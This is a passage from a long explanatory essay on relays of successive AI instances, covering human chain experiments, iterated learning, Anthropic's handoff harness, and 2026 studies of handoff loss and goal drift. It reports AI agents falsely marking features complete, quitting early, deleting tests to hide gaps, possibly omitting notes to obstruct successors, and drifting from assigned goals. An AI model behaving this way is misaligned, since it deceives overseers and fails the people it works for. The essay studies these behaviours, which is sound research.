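Successive AI instances usually do not overlap, nobody pays them, and they have nothing to sell. In the partnership example, an instance would take the −1 and be gone before the 2 arrived. Writing good notes takes time and room in its context window, and benefits only later instances and the people they work for. If an instance writes good notes anyway, the reason must be its training or its instructions.

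Lagunoff and Matsui (2004), in *Organizations and overlapping generations games*, studied a human version of this problem. The members in their model remember nothing from before their own time and depend on what their predecessors tell them. If sending messages reduces the sender's payoff, members can sustain the full range of cooperative outcomes only if they care somewhat about their successors. When messages are public, members with some care for their successors can sustain all these outcomes if the reduction is small or their care is strong.

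The harness can make messages take little effort by saving a log automatically, and it can let every later instance read that log. The care has to come from people outside the relay. The developer, who forms every instance much as older monks formed a novice, could score an instance's notes in training by how well a fresh instance works from them. The operator can also ask for notes that a newcomer could use.

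The developer has a reputation to protect, which gives it a reason to train instances that hand over their work well. But this incentive is strongest for things that customers notice. The library will see at once whether its loan program works, but may not discover for two years that the notes are too poor for anyone to repair the program.

An instance has no pay or career, so it also lacks some common human motives for sabotage. A freelance programmer who had written the library's program might leave the barcode scanner's fault out of the documentation, so that the library would have to hire her again when something broke. An instance would gain nothing by this, because it will have ended by then and a fresh instance will do the repair. Nor could it cheat a customer and retire on the profit, as a dishonest buyer of Honest A could.

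Other motives could remain. For example, training might give a model an aim that a well-informed successor would obstruct. An instance with no motive either way may still leave the scanner out of its notes because nothing prompted it to think of the next reader.

An operator can get some of the benefits of a relay succession by overlapping two instances. In the library project, the harness could start the fifth instance before the fourth ends, have it read the notes, and pass its questions back to the fourth. The fourth could answer from whatever was still in its context window, including details it had not thought worth writing down. Unlike a chief executive, it would not risk its job by preparing its successor well.

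## Laboratory groups whose members are replaced one by one

Companies choose whether to prepare a successor, and an army at war has many problems besides turnover, so their histories rarely show the effect of replacement alone. In a laboratory, the experimenter decides who leaves, when, and what a newcomer can see. Since the 1960s, researchers have run experiments that replace every member of a small group several times in an afternoon. They call the period between two replacements a generation, though it may last only a few minutes.

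### How long a planted judgment lasts

The first of these experiments used the autokinetic effect, an optical illusion in which a still point of light in a dark room seems to move. People can't check how far it moved, so they rely on each other's estimates. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif used this ambiguity to create a social norm in the laboratory, according to the encyclopedia article *Autokinetic Effect*.

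In 1961 Jacobs and Campbell tested how long such a norm would outlast the people who started it. Participants who judged alone thought the light moved about four inches. Others judged it with confederates, who posed as participants and reported 15 or 16 inches. A group of three might begin with two confederates and one real participant, who came to give similarly large estimates. The experimenters then replaced the confederates one at a time, and then the real participants in turn.

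The exaggeration lasted four or five generations after the last confederate left. In a group of three, everyone who has heard a confederate is gone after two more replacements, so later members were passing on an error from founders they had never met. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?*, a review of research methods, emphasizes that the error survived. But *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties*, by Baum, Richerson and colleagues, points out that the estimates shrank throughout and eventually returned to normal. Each newcomer could see the light as well as hear the others, and probably gave an estimate between what they saw and what they heard, so the next newcomer heard a slightly smaller exaggeration.

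This result could mean that replacement wears away any tradition, or only those that people have some reason to resist. Weick and Gilfillan distinguished these possibilities in 1971 with a three-player game. The experimenter announced a target, and each player chose a number without consulting the others, trying to make the three numbers add up to it. The first players learned either an easy strategy or a difficult one. Both were arbitrary, since other strategies could also hit the target. As newcomers replaced the original players, the groups kept the easy strategy but abandoned the difficult one. Replacement therefore did little harm to a tradition that was easy to follow, but gave groups an opportunity to drop one that took effort.

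Baum and colleagues studied traditions that affected how much money people earned. They recruited 278 students and put them in groups of four. Every 12 minutes, a newcomer replaced the longest-serving member, and this continued for 10 to 15 generations. Each group repeatedly had to agree on whether to solve a word puzzle on a red card or a blue one. Each member got 10 cents for a red puzzle and 25 cents for a blue one, but the group had to wait after a blue puzzle before continuing. Each puzzle took about a minute, and the earnings below are calculated from that time.

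| Wait after blue | Red, per minute | Blue, per minute | What the six groups did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10 cents | 12.5 cents | Weak preference for blue, with much fluctuation |
| 2 minutes | 10 cents | 8.3 cents | Preference for red overall, but two groups later shifted strongly toward blue |
| 3 minutes | 10 cents | 6.3 cents | Strong preference for red in every group by the fourth generation |

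No confederate had planted these traditions. The groups tended toward the choice that paid better in the long run, although solving times varied so much that the difference in pay was hard to notice. They agreed most when that difference was largest, but it cannot explain everything. It was larger with a one-minute wait than with a two-minute wait, yet the one-minute groups had the weaker preference. Perhaps people also disliked sitting idle.

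Members could also tell newcomers how to choose. The researchers sorted these statements into accurate information, "mythology" and plain orders, since a group can make a good choice for a bad reason. In an earlier experiment by Insko and colleagues, which Baum and colleagues describe, three groups of four made and traded origami, and a newcomer replaced a member of each group about every 20 minutes. Production rose over the generations, and experienced members kept telling newcomers what to do.

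### The same judgment from an office

Zucker used the moving light again in 1977 to test whether people pass on a judgment more faithfully when it seems to belong to an institution. She compared three settings. In the first, as in Jacobs and Campbell's experiment, a newcomer only heard another person's judgment. In the second, participants learned that they were working in a model organization, whose members came and went while its work stayed the same. The third added an office by giving the more experienced participant the title of Light Operator. That participant received the title only for having arrived earlier, so it was not evidence of better eyesight.

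Zucker ran separate experiments to test whether successive generations gave similar judgments, whether people kept their judgment when no one was there to enforce it, and whether they resisted someone who tried to change it. In all three, the judgment lasted best in the setting with the office and worst in the setting with neither an organization nor an office.

In a later review, Zucker (1987) defines something as institutional when people experience it as a rule or fact outside themselves and it belongs to a formal structure instead of to particular people. A newcomer may wonder whether a stranger's estimate is due to poor eyesight, but may take the Light Operator's estimate as the way the organization measures light, in which case his own impression is no longer a good reason to disagree.

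Some of the effect may have come from the instructions, because participants who hear that an organization stays the same while its members change could reasonably conclude that the experimenter wants consistent answers. Real organizations send newcomers the same message, so the result is still relevant to them, but the instructions make it unclear whether participants believed the judgment or only went along with it. The judgment was also false, and an office protected it from correction as effectively as it would have protected a true one.

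### Chains that have to solve problems

A group judging a light can only keep or lose what it started with, but other experiments give each generation a task at which it can improve on the last. Caldwell and Millen asked people to make paper airplanes that flew far, or tall towers of spaghetti and modeling clay. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* explains that results improved over successive attempts, although a different person made each attempt and everyone had the same amount of time. The later builders had no more practice than the first, but they had seen what other people made.

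The number of predecessors a newcomer can learn from also matters. Muthukrishna and colleagues gave people harder tasks, such as tying complex knots. In some chains each newcomer learned from one person, while in others five newcomers could each learn from five people. The review *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* reports that the second kind made much more progress. A newcomer with five examples can copy the best one, or use one to correct a step that another got wrong, which isn't possible with a single example.

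Tessler and colleagues (2021) tested how much people can pass on in writing alone. They designed simple video games whose rules players had to work out by trial and error. Each of the eight people in a chain played with two lives, then wrote a message for the next person to read before starting.

Later players got further and wasted fewer moves. Players wrote messages about how the game worked, which goals were worth pursuing, what was dangerous and which strategies succeeded. The chains improved much as people did when they played alone with unlimited lives, so the messages must have conveyed most of what a single player would have remembered. In 2026, other researchers adapted this design for AI instances.

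The games suited written messages well. A few sentences could describe the important rules, and a player who followed bad advice would soon lose a life and could correct the advice for the next person. Each player also started from the beginning, so nobody had to take over a half-finished attempt.

### Ten minutes each on one program

In 2018, the research organization Ought ran an experiment to find out whether people can solve hard problems piece by piece. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require writing a program. Each person worked for ten minutes, then left their notes and code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. This continued until someone got the right answer. The main difficulty was taking over half-finished work.

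Ninety-eight people signed up. They took 281 turns on 40 problems, about 47 hours in total, and solved four. Much of the failure may have causes other than the short turns. One of these players working alone would have needed about 20 to 90 minutes per problem. On average, each problem received seven turns, or 70 minutes, but 15 of the 40 received fewer than five. Some chains therefore stopped before a single programmer would have finished. Ought adds that some participants could not have solved such problems under any conditions. Nobody ran a careful comparison with people working alone.

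One failure is more informative because the chain had plenty of time. Forty-one people spent almost seven hours in total on the same problem and made substantial progress, but a mistake in one line of code remained at the end. A single programmer might have remembered being unsure of that line. In the relay, each player had to understand a long program before doubting any part of it, and had only ten minutes, which was barely enough to read it.

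Long notes caused a similar problem. One player opened a ten-page document that gave no clear next step and spent the entire turn reading it. The same player made the most progress when a predecessor had identified a small task that did not require understanding the full problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Some players eventually spent their turns tidying the notes for later players.

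People needed several attempts to learn to work this way. Ought observed that a group does best when its members make small contributions and make the work easier for the next person, instead of trying to get as far as they can themselves. It seemed to help to simplify the material for the next player, write tests for each part of the program, and keep a list that marked which tasks were ready to do. Tests are particularly useful in a relay because they let a newcomer check earlier work without trusting a stranger.

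In a related experiment by Ought, participants answered reading comprehension questions by breaking them into smaller questions, usually with 90 seconds for each piece. Questions that would take one person five or ten minutes took at least one or two hours this way. Ought concluded that the time limits made people frantic, and that it might be better to limit how much text each person could read and write.

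### How a chain returns to what its members already believed

Griffiths and Kalish (2007) mathematically analyzed chains in which each person learns only from the previous person's output, a process they called iterated learning. Each learner starts with a prior, the probabilities they assign to different beliefs before seeing evidence. They then update it using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. If all the learners share a prior and each adopts a belief at random according to its updated probability, each belief eventually appears in the chain as often as the prior implies, regardless of what the first member believed.

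Suppose human programmers maintain the library's loan program one after another. Each believes the library wants either to hide the records of returned books (belief A) or to delete them (belief B). The library wants them deleted. The first programmer knows this, but the others have not seen the library's request. Because most programs keep old records, their prior is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Each newcomer sees one piece of the previous programmer's work, which reflects that programmer's belief 70% of the time.

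1. Since the first programmer believes B, the second sees evidence for B with probability 0.7 and misleading evidence for A with probability 0.3.
2. If the evidence favors B, the second programmer's probability for B rises from 0.2 to (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 0.37. If it favors A, the probability falls to (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.10.
3. The chance that the second programmer adopts B is therefore 0.7 × 0.37 + 0.3 × 0.10, or about 0.29.

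By the same calculation, a programmer whose predecessor believed A adopts B with probability 0.18. After two handoffs, the chance of B is 0.29 × 0.29 + 0.71 × 0.18, or about 0.21. With further handoffs it settles at the prior, 0.20, as it would if the first programmer had believed A.

Better handoffs slow this down. In the table, each newcomer sees 1, 5 or 20 independent pieces of the previous programmer's work, and each piece is still right 70% of the time.

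| Pieces seen at each handoff | Chance of B after 1 handoff | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

With 20 pieces, B survives each handoff about nine times out of ten, but after ten handoffs the chain is more likely than not to have lost the library's wish. An experimenter who tested only one handoff might conclude that the method was safe.

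The result assumes, among other things, that people choose between beliefs in proportion to their probabilities. If they always adopted the more probable belief, one piece of evidence would never persuade anyone of B, because 0.37 is less than half. The library's wish would disappear at the first handoff and never come back. With five pieces of evidence, the long-run chance of B would be about 0.06, so the chain would exaggerate the bias it started with.

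The theory also assumes that learners get no evidence from outside the chain, so it doesn't contradict the experiments where people improved. Tessler's players lost lives when they were wrong, and builders could see when a tower fell, whatever the previous builder believed. The programmers in the example get no such correction, because the program seems to work whether they hide the records or delete them.

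Experiments with people fit the theory fairly well. In a study by Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky, participants learned how two quantities were related, and each person's test answers became the next person's training material. *Transmitting functions*, a guide to running such chains with the experiment software Dallinger, reports that the knowledge passed along gradually reverted to what the learners had believed beforehand. Most chains ended with a straight line on which both quantities rose together, even if they had started with a quite different relationship.

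Stories change in a similar way. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* describes an experiment where people in chains retold a story containing details that fitted gender stereotypes and details that went against them. The first two people in each chain repeated the details that went against the stereotypes, but further along, the details that fitted were more likely to survive and became more prominent in the story. The participants' prior beliefs may not fully explain this, because other studies found that people pass on stereotypes partly to get along with listeners they think share them.

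Retelling can also produce a rule that was not in the original story. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* used stories about an imaginary island with creatures called Glerks. In one, purple berries were poisonous to Glerks and therefore unsafe for them to eat. People retold the stories in chains of four. Across five stories and 368 completed chains, the researchers found that new norms could emerge even though the original stories gave only facts about danger.

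### One prior or many

Human successors have different priors, so a chain of people may not return to a single belief. Suppose every second programmer used to work in medical records and gives deletion a prior of 0.8, while the others give it 0.2. With one piece of evidence at each handoff, the chance of B would eventually alternate between 74% after a programmer from medical records and 26% after one of the others. The library would get an inconsistent program, but the inconsistency might prompt someone to ask what the library wanted.

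Instances of one model have the same prior because they have the same weights. They will not all act alike, since a prior of 0.2 for deletion means that about one in five would delete the records if it had no other information. But if the notes are thin, the relay moves toward the model's usual assumption, and no successor arrives with a different background that would push it back. Ten separate relays would tend to move toward the same assumption, so their agreement would be poor evidence that they had understood the library correctly.

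One advantage of a shared prior is that an operator can measure it before the project starts. The operator could ask a hundred fresh instances to handle returned books, without telling them what the library wants, and count how many delete the records. If only a few do, the notes need to be especially clear about deleting them. An employer can't do the same with a chain of people, because most of the successors haven't been hired yet.

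The operator can also give every instance the library's original request, word for word. Each instance then has evidence that does not depend on its predecessor, so the calculation for the chain no longer applies. The shared prior could still affect how an instance interprets the request, especially where the wording is vague, but earlier instances' errors need not add to that effect.

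## Software projects staffed by successive AI instances

Developers now use relays of AI instances for software that takes days to write. Mishra-Sharma reports in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (2026) that Claude needed roughly 2,000 sessions to build a C compiler, which translates C code into processor instructions. Many of those sessions could run in parallel. At first, the evidence on such projects came mostly from engineers describing what had worked for them. In 2026, researchers began to measure how much a relay loses when one instance hands off to the next, and why.

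### Anthropic's harness

In November 2025 Anthropic published a design for such projects to address two failures. When asked only to build something like a copy of the claude.ai chat website, even Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model, tended to attempt everything at once and often filled its context window in the middle of a feature. The next instance had to guess what the half-written code was for, and spent much of its time getting the basic website to work again. The second failure came later in the project, when an instance would see that much of the software already worked and declare the job finished.

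Anthropic's solution gives the first instance, the initializer, a different job from the rest. It expands the request into a list of features, more than 200 for the chat website. The entry for the button that starts a new conversation, for example, lists five steps for checking it and is marked as not yet working. The initializer also creates a progress file and a script that starts the website. It saves the first version of the code in git, which keeps earlier versions so that a later instance can go back to one that worked.

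Every later instance follows the same procedure:

1. It reads the progress file and the history of changes.
2. It starts the website and tests the basic functions, so that it can repair anything its predecessor broke.
3. It picks the most important unfinished feature and builds only that one.
4. It tries the feature in a browser as a user would, and marks it as working only if it passes.
5. It saves the code with a description of the change and updates the progress file.

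The fourth step deals with another failure that Anthropic observed: Claude marked features as complete without noticing that they did not work for a user. Testing in a browser helped greatly, although Claude could not see some pop-up windows, and features that relied on them tended to have more bugs. The instructions also forbid later instances to delete or rewrite the tests, since this could hide a missing feature. Anthropic gives no figures comparing relays with and without each part of the design, so its article is good evidence that these failures occur but weaker evidence of how much each remedy helps.

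An instance may end without warning, unlike an official who knows when he will retire. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the documentation for a feature that lets Claude keep files between sessions, therefore includes an instruction to "ASSUME INTERRUPTION" and record progress along the way. Mishra-Sharma, who used Claude to write a program that predicts properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang, recommends also listing failed approaches and why they failed, because later sessions otherwise repeat them. In that project, Claude could also compare its results with those of an established program, which gave each session evidence that did not come from its predecessors. But for a while it made the comparison with only one set of input values, which made it much less likely to catch errors.

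### A founder among the shift workers

Engineers on successive shifts have the same job and standing, but the initializer decides what the project will contain, what counts as finished, and what later instances may not change. *Solving Anthropic Memory Gaps in Long-Running Agents*, a critical blog post by flyingpenguin, objects to the comparison with shift work for this reason and likens the initializer to a parent who passes on a culture. A founder may be a closer comparison, because the initializer ends before its successors start and can influence them only through what it has written.

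According to a footnote in Anthropic's article, this founder, the initializer, differs from later instances only in its first prompt and has the same tools and general instructions. Its authority comes from going first and from the order to its successors not to rewrite its list. Benedict let each abbot adapt the Rule to the climate and the monks, but the early harness left later instances little room to correct a bad plan. Prabaker and Wilson of Anthropic explain in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (2026) that the initializer could list hundreds of features and so force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions.

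In a later harness, Anthropic gave the founding role less power. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product description but leaves most technical details open, because an early mistake about them would affect everything built afterwards. Before each stage, one agent proposes what it will build and how to check it, and a separate evaluator challenges the proposal until the two agree. For one stage of a program for making video games, the agents settled on 27 criteria.

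The blog post also argues that Anthropic is treating the model's dispositions as if they were gaps in its notes. A model that declares its work finished too early has a bad habit, which a checklist can only restrain. Later events partly support this, since a new model, rather than better notes, largely ended Sonnet 4.5's habit of wrapping up early. But even an instance with excellent habits would need the progress file to find out which features its predecessors had finished.

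### Repairs that outlive the fault

Fresh starts had countered early finishing, but with Opus 4.5 they became what Anthropic called "dead weight". Its engineers conclude that every part of a harness rests on an assumption about what the model cannot do by itself, which may stop being true when a new model arrives.

It was not obvious which parts had become unnecessary. The engineer who worked on the later harness first cut it back radically, but then could not match its earlier performance or tell which of the missing parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better. The next model, Opus 4.6, did not need the division into stages, and the building agent worked coherently for more than two hours without it. The engineer kept the planner, because without it the builder attempted a less ambitious product. The engineer also kept the evaluator, but had it check the work only at the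 end of a run. In a program for composing music, the evaluator found that the record button captured no sound and that users could not move clips along the timeline. It was most useful for work at the edge of what the model could do reliably, and unnecessary for easier work.

The American services in Vietnam also kept a routine, the short tour, that had begun for other reasons, but officers' careers and ideas of fairness had come to depend on it. Nobody's promotion depends on a component of a harness, so an engineer can delete it and run the same project again, which took about four hours and cost $124 for the music program.

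Someone still has to remember why the component is there. Anthropic's articles attribute the habit of finishing early to Sonnet 4.5, but in their talk Prabaker and Wilson attribute it to Opus 4.5 and say it disappeared with Opus 4.6. If people at the same company can disagree about this within months, an instance inside the harness is unlikely to work out whether a fresh start still serves a purpose.

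### The cost of one handoff

A successor can recover some of what its predecessor did from the code alone. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured how much extra work this takes. They gave 75 real software problems to Qwen, a small open model, and interrupted it at up to three points: after its first change to the code, after its first test result, and after its first change following a failed test. After each of the 181 interruptions, a fresh instance took over with the original task, the code as it stood, and one of four kinds of information about the earlier work.

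The table gives results for Qwen taking over from Qwen, except that the message lengths cover all three successor models. Steps, tokens and message lengths are medians. A step is one action by the model or one response from its tools, and a token is a short piece of text.

| Information about the earlier work | Length of the opening message | Steps | Tokens read in total | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
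| None | 7,200 characters | 99 | 1.63 million | 46.4% |
| Full log | 87,000 characters | 41 | 0.81 million | 52.5% |
| Free-form summary | 9,800 characters | 53 | 0.60 million | 51.4% |
| Notes with fixed headings | 10,000 characters | 55 | 0.66 million | 50.8% |

The full log made the opening message about twelve times as long but halved total reading, because the successor no longer had to reopen files and repeat tests to find out what had happened. The other two successors, Gemma and Devstral, also saved work with every kind of information. Across all three, the median number of steps fell by 20% to 59%.

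The effect on the share of problems solved was smaller. The full log raised it by 6 to 15 percentage points, while the two kinds of notes clearly helped only Devstral. These rates include 61 interruptions where the code was already correct and the successor only had to avoid breaking it. In the 110 cases where the work was unfinished, successors solved 14% to 24% with no information and 24% to 28% with the most helpful kind. Most of the unfinished problems stayed unsolved whatever the predecessor left behind, probably because they were too hard for these models.

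Information helped most after a failed test, when the best kind raised Devstral's success rate by 19 points. The code does not show which test failed, or that the last change was an attempt to fix it. The result fits Mishra-Sharma's advice to write down failures.

Each chain in this experiment had only one handoff, and every successor received the original description of the problem. A long project adds another difficulty, because a later instance may have to work from a summary of a summary.

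### Eight lives in an unfamiliar world

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied longer chains with a design adapted from Tessler's experiment with human players. Liu built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps indicate how to set the dials. The first button starts a timed operation and the second completes it, but only if the dials are right and the agent has made one further move beforehand. If the agent does not complete the operation within three moves, everything stops. The agent starts without knowing any of this, including the goal.

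An agent plays each world in "lives", which are limited to between 13 and 60 moves depending on the world, and scores 0 to 5 marks according to how far it gets. Each new life keeps the world's rules but changes its layout or starting values. The next player therefore benefits greatly from a note that states the rules, but hardly at all from a list of winning moves.

The notes could hold up to 300 characters, roughly two or three sentences. To check that this was enough, Liu wrote a note for each world that stated all its rules within the limit. With these notes, the weakest model in the study reached the goal in 95.8% of its lives, compared with 0.6% without any knowledge of the rules. So if agents did badly with notes from other agents, it was because those notes lacked the rules, not because the rules didn't fit or were too hard to follow.

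Liu compared four ways of playing eight lives in a row:

| Condition | What the player of each life receives | What the writer of the note can read |
|---|---|---|
| Relay | A 300-character note | The previous note and the writer's own life |
| Compaction relay | A 300-character note | The same, plus the full record of all earlier lives |
| Record relay | The full record of all earlier lives | There is no note |
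| Memory | Everything, because one agent plays all eight lives | There is no note |

The record contains the screens and the actions but not the agent's reasoning. In the first three conditions, a new agent plays each life. Two other conditions show the limits of the scale. In Solo, an agent plays a single life with no information, and in Oracle, the agent has Liu's own note.

All six models learned less in a chain than alone. The scores below are average marks, with Relay and Memory averaged over lives five to eight. The last column shows when a single agent with memory had reached the score of the chain's eighth player.

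| Model | Solo | Relay | Memory | Oracle | Lives with memory that equal eight generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 4.0 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 4.1 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 3.9 |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 2.5 |
| gpt-6-luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 3.9 |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 3.0 |

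For four of the six models, eight generations were roughly equivalent to four lives. The chains improved slowly but were still improving at the end.

The difference came mainly from worlds that were moderately hard for the model being tested. In the 13 worlds that gpt-6.1-sol could solve within two lives when it kept its memory, the chain lost almost nothing (0.03 marks). In the 23 that it solved only after more than four lives or never solved, the chain lost 1.01 marks. The weaker models lost little in the hardest worlds because they learned little there even with memory. A better model therefore still has this loss, but on harder problems.

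### Splitting the loss into three parts

Relay differs from Memory in three ways: a new agent takes over after each life, the account of the past shrinks to 300 characters, and each writer works from a note that is itself a summary. Two intermediate conditions, Record relay and Compaction relay, make it possible to separate these effects. Liu ran all four conditions on the ten worlds where each of three models had lost the most. For gpt-6.1-sol, the average marks were 4.24 with Memory, 4.29 with Record relay, 3.47 with Compaction relay and 1.65 with Relay.

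- The total loss is Memory minus Relay: 4.24 − 1.65 = 2.59 marks.
- Changing the agent accounts for Memory minus Record relay: 4.24 − 4.29 = −0.05. Both conditions preserve every screen and action, but only the agent with memory lived through them.
- Compressing the past once accounts for Record relay minus Compaction relay: 4.29 − 3.47 = 0.82. In both, a new agent plays each life, but only one of them squeezes the record into 300 characters.
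- Compressing it repeatedly accounts for Compaction relay minus Relay: 3.47 − 1.65 = 1.82. The notes are equally short, but in Relay the writer cannot go back to the record.

The three parts add up to the total (−0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82 = 2.59). Repeated compression accounts for 70% of the total, and the change of agent accounts for none of it.

The choice of worlds probably exaggerates the total loss, because some will have been among the ten worst through the Relay agents' bad luck. This also makes repeated compression look more harmful. Liu avoided the problem by running Compaction relay on all 56 worlds for this model, and it still recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks lost, or about 60%. The finding that changing agents does no harm is safer still, because any good luck the agents with memory had in the ten worlds would have made the change look more harmful than it was.

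The other two models differed somewhat. For gpt-6-astra, repeated compression made up 82% of the loss. Fresh agents with the full record scored about half a mark higher than the agent with memory, perhaps because they were less likely to stick with its early guesses. For the weaker gpt-5.6-terra, repeated compression made up only 40% of the loss, and a single compression accounted for about as much. This model was worse at summarizing even when it had all the information.

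### Why better instructions did not help

A summary contains what its writer has understood, and some rules take several instances to understand. Suppose the fault in the library's barcode scanner had been harder to find. In the second session one loan fails, so the instance retypes the number and carries on. In the third, a different loan fails. Each failure looks like a slip, and neither instance mentions it in the notes. Comparing the two barcodes would show that both begin with a zero, but the fourth instance cannot compare them if it has only the notes. With the logs of both sessions, it might find the pattern and could then explain it to its successors in one line.

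Liu's grading of the notes fits this explanation. Each world has a list of facts, 323 in all, and a separate model judged whether a note stated each one correctly, stated it wrongly or left it out. With gpt-6.1-sol, the share of facts that the Relay notes stated correctly rose from 30% after the first life to 50% after the fifth, then stayed there. When a note left out a fact, the next writer supplied it only 14% of the time. In a set of 12 worlds that included the ten worst, the later notes stated 24% of the facts correctly when the writer had only the previous note, and 47% when the writer could read the record.

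Chains were better at keeping facts than at finding them. A correct fact was still correct in the next note 89% of the time. This measured rate is analogous to the monthly retention rate in the aircraft study. Losses still add up over a chain. If every fact had the same chance of surviving each rewriting, a fact in the first note would have about a 50% chance of surviving the six further rewritings needed to reach the eighth player (0.89⁶ ≈ 0.50). Errors also lasted, because when a note stated a fact wrongly, the next note repeated the error 60% of the time and corrected it only 16% of the time.

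Asking the writers to change how they wrote made little difference because they had not worked out the missing rules. The table shows the average marks for gpt-6.1-sol in its ten worst worlds.

| Request to the writer | Length limit | Marks | Marks with the plain request at the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise the note you inherited | 300 | 1.98 | 1.65 |
| List what is confirmed, ruled out and still open | 300 | 1.57 | 1.65 |
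| List what is confirmed, ruled out and still open | 600 | 1.95 | 2.48 |
| Mark what you verified and record what you cannot explain | 1,500 | 3.49 | 3.83 |

The last column also shows that allowing longer notes helped. Ordinary Relay notes of 1,500 characters scored 3.83, more than the 3.47 this model scored with 300-character notes written from the full record. Letting the writer of a 1,500-character note read the record didn't help further, and the score was again 3.47. Longer notes have room for observations that the writer does not yet understand, so a successor can still combine them with its own.

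Relying on summaries of summaries hurt results when the summaries were very short, but for gpt-6.1-sol the harm disappeared once the notes were about six times as long as a typical statement of the rules, which qualifies Liu's main result. Few software projects could keep notes on that scale. If the essential facts about a program fill fifty pages, notes six times as long would fill three hundred.

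Liu does not claim that losses in real software would be as large as in these worlds, which are small and artificial so that all their rules can be listed. In software, each instance also receives all the code and tests from the one before, which provide evidence that is missing in the worlds. People might also do better than the models. The human chains in Tessler's experiment learned about as fast as individuals, but those players kept returning to the same game, and nobody has yet compared people with models in Liu's worlds.

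### Keeping the original record

Liu recommends storing the raw record outside the context window and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. Anthropic keeps the full log in its hosted service for a similar reason. It is hard to know which old material a later step will need, and a harness that summarizes or discards it without a stored copy can't recover it. A full log can also preserve the kind of detail that Fogbank's makers could not write down because they did not know it mattered.

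But the record keeps growing, and someone has to read it. If each writer rereads every life so far, eight lives require 36 readings (1 + 2 + … + 8), compared with eight if each writer reads only its own. Rereading everything over 2,000 sessions would require about two million. A long project therefore has to search its record or return to it only occasionally.

In *Mem++*, Yehia, Abdelkareem and colleagues (2026) tested a searchable memory that stores every document whole, with its date and any known author, without having a model summarize anything in advance. To answer a question, it retrieves the most relevant documents from the period in question and passes them to the model. For example, an organization might set a policy in March, revise it in June and reverse it in September, each time in a new document. This memory can still retrieve the June revision to show what the policy was in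 July, whereas a memory that overwrites old facts would hold only the September version.

The test used 443 documents from a fictional organization and 73 questions about its decisions. With a small OpenAI model from 2025, Mem++ scored 57.6%, compared with 44.5% for the best memory system that rewrote or restructured documents as they arrived. A conventional search through chunks of the original text scored 55.0%, so most of Mem++'s advantage seems to come from keeping the original text rather than from how it searches. Putting the whole history into the prompt scored 17.8%. A stronger model might handle that much text better, but the result shows that a record is of little use to a model that cannot find the right part of it. No method scored above 23% on questions about the chain of reasons behind a decision.

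### A replaceable worker and an irreplaceable log

An adviser who went home from Vietnam took with him knowledge that his successor could not get from the files, but in Liu's worlds, a successor with the full record did as well as the agent that had produced it. One reason is that the record held everything the earlier agent had seen on the screen, whereas an adviser's reports omitted most of what he saw and heard. Another is that an instance can read the entire record before its first move and interpret it with the same general abilities as its predecessor.

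A company that depends on an experienced engineer tries to delay her retirement or have her train a replacement. A relay gains much less from keeping one instance running, if it keeps the logs. In Liu's experiment, replacing the instance caused almost no loss. Most of the loss for the two stronger models came from writing each short summary from the previous one.

For the library's loan program, the harness could save each session's log and have the fourth instance write its notes from all four logs and the original request, instead of updating the third instance's notes. Five sessions are few enough for this, but in a project of 2,000, no instance could read everything, and a new instance would again depend on someone else's judgment about which parts of the record were worth reading.

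## Whether successive AI instances keep the goal

Liu's hidden-rule worlds measured how well a relay keeps its knowledge, but did not tempt any instance to pursue a different goal. Goal drift occurs when an AI agent departs from its original goal over a long task. Researchers first measured it in single agents with long histories. In 2026 they also tested what happens when a different model takes over such a history, or when a fresh instance has only notes about it.

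### Taking over a fund that has changed course

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) devised a test in which an agent manages the stocks of a fictional investment fund. Its assigned goal is either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in, and it cannot do both. Each quarter it buys and sells stocks while receiving news reports and letters that press it toward the other goal, though none orders it to switch.

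All four models in the 2025 study drifted from their goal to some degree, but they drifted less when the instructions stated it more forcefully, for example by calling profit the agent's "one and only goal". Filling the context window with one repeated token had little effect on drift, which suggests that distance from the instructions is not enough to cause it. Replacing the agent's earlier replies with random strings had a larger effect, which grew with the number of replies replaced. Agents therefore seem to imitate whatever the record shows them doing, although most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant.

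A successor that reads its predecessor's log has a pattern to imitate before it makes its first decision. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested whether newer models would follow it. They scored the fund's holdings each quarter:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget

If an agent with $10 million puts $7 million into stocks that fit the goal and $3 million into stocks that don't, its drift score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. When the agent invests the whole budget, the score equals the share in stocks that don't fit the goal.

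The newer models showed almost no drift from their goal when they worked alone under pressure for 30 quarters, but the weaker GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, drifted. The researchers then took a run in which GPT-4o-mini had been instructed to maximize profit but had moved into green stocks, and had the other models continue it for ten more quarters. Each successor received the original instructions and the full, unsummarized message history. The table also covers two other tests.

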